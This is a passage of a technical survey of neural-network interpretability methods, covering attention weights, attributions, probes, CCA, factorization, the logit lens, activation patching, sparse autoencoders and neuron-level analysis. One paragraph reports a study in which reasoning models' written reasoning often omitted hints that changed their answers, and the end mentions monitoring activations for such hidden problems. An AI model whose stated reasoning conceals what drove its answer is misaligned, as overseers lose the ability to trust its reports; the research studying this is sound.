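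Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but not the search for alternative attention weights. They argued that a trained part of the network computes the weights, so weights that an experimenter sets by hand for one review don't belong to any real model. The search also has a lot of freedom, because an average film review has 179 tokens and the output is a single number.

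They ran four experiments of their own:

- They fixed all the weights to be equal. On two news datasets the model did almost as well as before, so attention there had little to explain.
- They trained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary anyway. For notes without diabetes they varied a great deal, which makes the alternatives found there less striking.
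- They trained complete models to imitate the original's predictions with different attention. This worked, but the weights moved less far than in Jain and Wallace's search.
- They gave fixed attention weights to a simple model that sees each word without its context. On film reviews its F1 score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal ones and 0.700 with those of a trained imitator.

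Attention weights contain information about which words are useful, and most substitute weights lack it. But a whole model can be trained to give nearly the same answers with different attention, so an attention heatmap isn't the only possible explanation of a prediction. How easily such a model can be found depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that training for this purpose didn't produce different attention for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

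Attention weights are harder to interpret as attributions in a transformer than in a single attention layer, because a transformer applies attention repeatedly to hidden states that already mix several tokens. Ferrando and colleagues add that a weight doesn't reflect the size of the vector it multiplies, so a very small vector contributes little even when its weight is large.

### Evidence from large language models

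In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) compared these methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a much newer model than GPT2-XL. They replaced the embeddings of the top-ranked tokens with zeros and measured the probability of the correct next token, then did the reverse, keeping only the top-ranked tokens. The score is the second probability minus the first, so higher is better.

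| Method | Factual recall | Questions about a passage | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Gradient times input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Last-layer attention | 19.57 | 60.08 | 11.89 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

On factual recall, the task most like the Shakespeare question, gradient times input was in practice no better than chance, though it did find relevant words when the answer was in a passage. Attention from the last layer beat it on all three tasks, which weakens the case for rejecting attention in favor of simple gradients. The top method is Jantsch and colleagues' own, but that gives them little reason to favor one older method over another. A bigger problem is that they zeroed embeddings without retraining the model, so its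 inputs were unlike any it was trained on. The figures may also differ for Ecco's version of gradient times input, which uses a norm.

This test fixes the number of tokens, which avoids a bias in some other tests. Huang and Chan (2026) explain the bias in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. Those tests keep each word with a probability equal to its attribution score, so a method that gives higher scores can look better just because it keeps more text. A method that scores three words 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 keeps 2.4 of them on average, while one that scores them 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 keeps 0.8. After Huang and Chan adjusted the scores so that every method kept the same amount, no method was consistently best at finding words that were enough to preserve the output.

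Longer answers are also harder to attribute because each generated token can influence later ones, as the Shakespeare example shows on a small scale. When GPT2-XL produces "64", its own "15" is part of the input, and the name helped to produce that "15". Scoring only the direct effect of each input on "64" misses the name's indirect effect through "15". *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) presents a method that traces influence back through the generated tokens. In tests on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the method improved faithfulness scores on mathematics problems by 16 percent on average.

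Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which provides a possible explanation that the 2021 reading list doesn't include. This reasoning is easier to read than a heatmap, but the model generates it just as it generates the answer, and it may not describe what produced that answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions, selected the cases where a hint changed the model's answer, and checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. It did in 25 percent of those cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek R1. Both models date from early 2025, so the rates may differ for current ones.

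## Reading a network's internal representations

A model's written reasoning is itself an output, so an engineer who doubts it has to look at the values the network computed along the way. Ecco records hidden states, which are the lists of numbers passed from layer to layer, and neuron activations, which come from inside the feed-forward network. In BERT, the feed-forward network expands each token's list to 3,072 numbers, one per neuron, before shrinking it again. The recorded values have no labels, and Ecco offers four ways to interpret them: probes, canonical correlation analysis, matrix factorization and the logit lens.

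### What a probe's accuracy measures

Ecco's probes are linear. For each possible label, such as "noun", a probe multiplies the numbers representing a token by a set of weights and adds up the results to get a score. It then predicts the label with the highest score. The researcher trains these weights on labeled examples and leaves the language model unchanged.

Alammar used probes to test whether BERT's neuron activations contain information about parts of speech, because earlier studies had concentrated on hidden states. He trained the probes on 67 percent of 10,000 tagged English tokens, tested them on the other 33 percent and averaged five runs. At layer 3, the probes reached 94.7 percent accuracy on hidden states and 84.7 percent on feed-forward activations.

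A probe can reach high accuracy on part-of-speech tagging by identifying each word and memorizing its tag, because many English words are nearly always the same part of speech. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same one wherever the word appeared, and trained a second probe on those tags. A probe can succeed at this control task only by memorizing. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones.

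On ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe and a small neural network both scored about 97 percent on the real tags. On the random tags, the linear probe scored 71.2 percent and the network 92.8, so their selectivities were 26.0 and 4.5. The network had mostly used its extra flexibility to memorize. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced its accuracy on the real tags.

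Alammar reports selectivity for BERT too, and subtracting it from accuracy gives the score on the random tags:

| BERT layer | Feed-forward: real tags | Feed-forward: random tags | Hidden state: real tags | Hidden state: random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.3 | 78.5 | 93.6 | 75.7 |
| 2 | 87.3 | 51.4 | 94.2 | 73.3 |
| 3 | 84.7 | 50.1 | 94.7 | 70.8 |
| 4 | 94.2 | 75.3 | 94.9 | 67.4 |

He reads the dip at layers 2 and 3 as a sign that the feed-forward activations hold less syntactic information there, and suggests that different layers may store different parts of it. But between layers 1 and 3, accuracy on random tags drops by 28.4 points, while accuracy on real tags drops by only 8.6. Perhaps the word itself is harder to identify from the activations at layer 3, which alone would lower accuracy on real tags. Hewitt and Liang had seen a milder case in ELMo, whose first layer gave slightly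 higher accuracy than the second but clearly lower selectivity. They suggested that word identity was easier to read from the first layer.

Memorization probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The hidden states at BERT's last layer score 52.3 percent on random tags, close to the 50.1 percent of the feed-forward activations at layer 3, but they reach 89.0 percent on the real tags. The layer 3 activations therefore still seem to fall a few points short on the real tags. A better test would score the probes only on words that didn't occur in the training portion, since memorized tags wouldn't help with those.

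Selectivity also has problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but has only one tag in a control task, so the task rewards pure memorization and doesn't look much like language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control scores fell substantially when the researchers replaced the trained language model with a random one. The scores therefore depend partly on the representation, which undermines selectivity as a measure of the probe alone but supports using control scores to compare layers, as above.

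Even a perfect probe would show only that the information is available. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes a common belief that linear probes reveal the features a model uses, while complex ones may find features it doesn't. Finding a feature with a simple probe makes it more plausible that the model uses that feature, but doesn't prove it. According to *What do your logits know?* (2026), probes have recovered the correct answer from the hidden states of models that gave an invented one, so the correct answer was available but didn't determine the output.

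TCAV is a related method best known from image classifiers. It finds a direction in a layer's values that separates examples of a concept, such as stripes, from other images. It then uses gradients to estimate how often a small step in that direction would raise the score for a class such as "zebra".

### Comparing layers with canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis, or CCA, needs no labels. It takes two tables of activations for the same tokens, perhaps the hidden states and the feed-forward activations of one layer. It looks for a weighted sum of the columns in the first table and a weighted sum of the columns in the second that rise and fall together as closely as possible:

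ρ = max over a, b of corr(Xa, Yb)

X and Y are the two tables, and a and b are the lists of weights. The method then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and combines the correlations into a score. A score of zero means no correlation, and a score of one means each table is a linear transformation of the other.

Suppose one layer represents each token by two numbers, p and q, and another by p + q and p − q. No single column matches, but CCA gives a score of one because either pair can be calculated from the other. This makes CCA useful for comparing layers or models whose neurons have no common order. However, the score doesn't depend on what the numbers represent. It is one whether p and q stand for the token's position in the sentence and its length, or for its tense and grammatical number. CCA could show how far BERT's feed-forward activations differ from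 its hidden states at layer 3, but not whether they differ in syntax or in word identity.

The score can also be high when the two tables are unrelated. With 3,072 neurons and a passage of 500 tokens, there are so many weights to choose that plain CCA can match almost any two tables perfectly. Ecco also includes variants such as SVCCA, which first reduces each table to its main directions. Even then, a user needs many more tokens than directions for a high score to be meaningful.

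### Grouping neurons by factorization

DistilGPT2, a small version of GPT-2, has 18,432 feed-forward neurons across its six layers, far too many to inspect one at a time. Non-negative matrix factorization, or NMF, summarizes them as a handful of patterns. It starts from a table A with a row for each neuron and a column for each token, and looks for two smaller tables, with no negative entries, whose product comes close to it:

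A ≈ W × H

H gives the strength of each pattern, or factor, at each token, and W gives each neuron's weight in each factor. Three invented neurons responding to "1, 2," show how this works:

| Neuron | "1" | "," | "2" | "," | Weight in number factor | Weight in comma factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The number factor is active at "1" and "2", and the comma factor is active at the commas. Together they reproduce the table exactly. Neuron C belongs to both factors, although it simply fires at every token.

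In Alammar's first Ecco article, DistilGPT2 continues a count, and one factor tracks the numbers while another tracks the commas. The number factor includes 5,449 neurons and the comma factor 8,542. They share 4,365, about four-fifths of the number factor's neurons. If membership in the two groups were unrelated, about 2,525 neurons would be in both. Some of the excess may come from neurons like C. Either way, the colors in the display don't mark separate groups of number neurons and comma neurons.

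The user chooses how many factors to extract and names them, and a different number or passage can produce different factors. When Alammar extracted ten factors from the first layer's response to a passage of Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground*, one seemed to follow pronouns, while others were active at the beginning, middle or end of the text. He takes those others as evidence that some neurons are sensitive to position. A user who saw only the highlighted words could easily think the neurons were responding to the content of the story's opening.

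Feature visualization is a way to study a chosen neuron by altering an image step by step until the neuron fires as strongly as possible.

### The logit lens

A blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020, in *interpreting GPT*. The largest GPT-2 model holds 1,600 numbers for each token. After the last layer, it multiplies them by a large table to get a score, or logit, for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same calculation after earlier layers:

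scores after layer ℓ = U × norm(hₗ)

Here hₗ is the hidden state, norm is the model's usual rescaling and U is its output table. The result shows which token the model would produce if it skipped the remaining layers.

In nostalgebraist's examples, the first layers often give nonsense, the middle layers give words of roughly the right kind, and the later layers refine the choice. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens at first shows "oreceptor" (making "autoreceptor") and later the correct "oregressive".

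Ecco plots the rank of a chosen token at every layer. In one of Alammar's examples, "London" rises from rank 37 to rank 1 at the last layer. This doesn't show that the last layer stores the fact. An earlier layer may already have retrieved the city in a form that the output table doesn't map to "London", or attention may have copied it from another token, where an earlier layer had computed it. Rank is also relative, so "London" can move up merely because other tokens moved down.

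nostalgebraist's post gives an example of what the lens can miss. The text mentions "plasma", then repeats the phrase "when people say", and GPT-2 correctly predicts "plasma" again. The lens ranks the word near the top only in the last few layers, though the model must have kept some record of it to copy. He also points out that a network could do the same computation as GPT-2 but rotate its internal values at each layer. The lens would show gibberish for that network, even though its outputs would be identical to GPT-2's.

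The tuned lens, a later version, therefore learns a separate translation for each layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) presented the Jacobian lens, a method for finding concepts that a model is poised to put into words. It measures how small changes at a middle layer would affect what comes later, and averages these effects over many tokens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain in *Circuits Updates* that some tokens contribute very noisy measurements, so their improved version groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings.

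### Testing causes by changing activations

In the Ecco paper, Alammar gave DistilGPT2 the words "The keys to the cabinet" and plotted the ranks of "is" and "are" at each layer. "Is" ranked higher in the first five of the six layers, and the correct "are" overtook it only in the last. He leaves the reason open, and finding it would take an experiment.

One hypothesis is that the early layers match the verb to the nearest noun, "cabinet", and the last layer corrects this. Another is that the early layers rank "is" higher whatever the nouns are, because it is the more common word. Testing the prompt "The key to the cabinets" would help to distinguish these hypotheses. The early layers should favor "are" if they follow the nearest noun and "is" if they follow word frequency. Alammar wants visualizations to lead to hypotheses like these, a view he credits to a 2020 paper by Matthew Leavitt and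 Ari Morcos.

With a new prompt, the researcher can still observe only the inputs, the outputs and whatever the lens can read. To test whether an internal value causes the answer, the researcher has to change that value. In the "London" example, the researcher could run a similar prompt whose answer is "Paris", record one of its hidden states, and paste it into the London run at the same layer and token position. If the model then answers "Paris", that hidden state carried the information that determined the city. Repeating the swap at other layers and positions shows how that information moves through the network.

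Researchers can check a probe in the same way, by erasing the direction it reads and seeing whether the model's behavior changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), includes this technique, which is called amnesic probing.

A successful swap doesn't show where a fact is stored. Replacing the final hidden state always changes the answer, wherever the fact is stored, because the model calculates the answer directly from that state. A failed swap is also ambiguous, since several parts of the network may supply the same fact.

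Researchers may also misinterpret what a changed activation represents in the network. John Hewitt, who helped devise control tasks, showed this with steering vectors, lists of numbers that researchers add to hidden states to alter a model's behavior. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) reports that a single vector can steer a model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is applied. Two vectors that each work for one task can, when added together, steer towards a third, unrelated one. Hewitt trained these vectors to behave this way, so they don't prove that directions found by probes are equally unreliable, but they are a reason not to assume that a direction represents a concept just because adding it once had the expected effect.

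### Sparse autoencoders, circuits and the return to neurons

By the early 2020s, many researchers had stopped trying to interpret individual neurons because a single neuron could respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts to represent than neurons stores unrelated concepts in overlapping sets of neurons.

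Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to separate them. Like NMF, an autoencoder rebuilds activations from non-negative parts, here called features, but it usually has more features than there are neurons and learns from a great deal of text. A typical one minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ fᵢ

where x is the original list of activations, x̂ the rebuilt one and fᵢ the strength of feature i. The second term penalizes every active feature, so only a few are on at once. In 2023, Anthropic researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread used the method to get features with clearer single meanings than the neurons had. They later scaled it up to Claude 3 Sonnet, in another article in the Transformer Circuits Thread. The weaknesses that Barez and colleagues discuss include duplicate features and features that change when training starts from a different random seed.

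Circuit tracing, which Ameisen and colleagues applied to large language models in 2025, connects features into a diagram of how the model gets from input to output. For a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a diagram might show "Dallas" activating a Texas feature, which in turn raises the score of "Austin". The researcher can then suppress the Texas feature and see whether that score falls. Much of this work traces a replacement model, in which learned features replace the original feed-forward networks. The diagram may then describe the replacement better than the original model, which is the same objection Rudin raises to imitations. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) developed a way to trace circuits through the model's own neurons, without a replacement model. They found that these neurons describe a computation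 as sparsely as autoencoder features do.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the old evidence for superposition was misread and that most neurons are understandable as they are. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90 percent of these halves have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. In 2023, an automated project he had started at OpenAI found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Both the models and the tools changed in between, so the increase doesn't measure the change in either one. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90 percent figure also depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations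 are included.

Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026) examines what neurons add to the output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for a question about password cracking and for one about the Gospels. In both cases it raises the score of "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, which explains what otherwise looks like a random mixture. An automated description of when the neuron fires didn't mention John, and Ecco's neuron view, which also relies on firing, would miss the connection too. The neuron raises the score through negative activations, which NMF can't represent.

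In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. They also switched neurons off to test how models recall facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. A fact can therefore be readable even though no single neuron or layer stores it.

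Explaining a model's output neuron by neuron could take a lot of reading. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2 percent of certain neuron activations in one model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. They concede that some neurons have several unrelated meanings. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9 percent limit to 23 models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more of them in total. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each of those neurons has a clear description, nobody can read 286,000 descriptions to explain one token, so people would still need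 something like NMF's factors or a circuit diagram to summarize them.

Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its focus from decomposing whole models to safety work that could be useful within 18 months, such as monitoring activations for problems that a model's written reasoning doesn't reveal. Neurons have an advantage for this work because they need no extra training. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that selected neurons generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.
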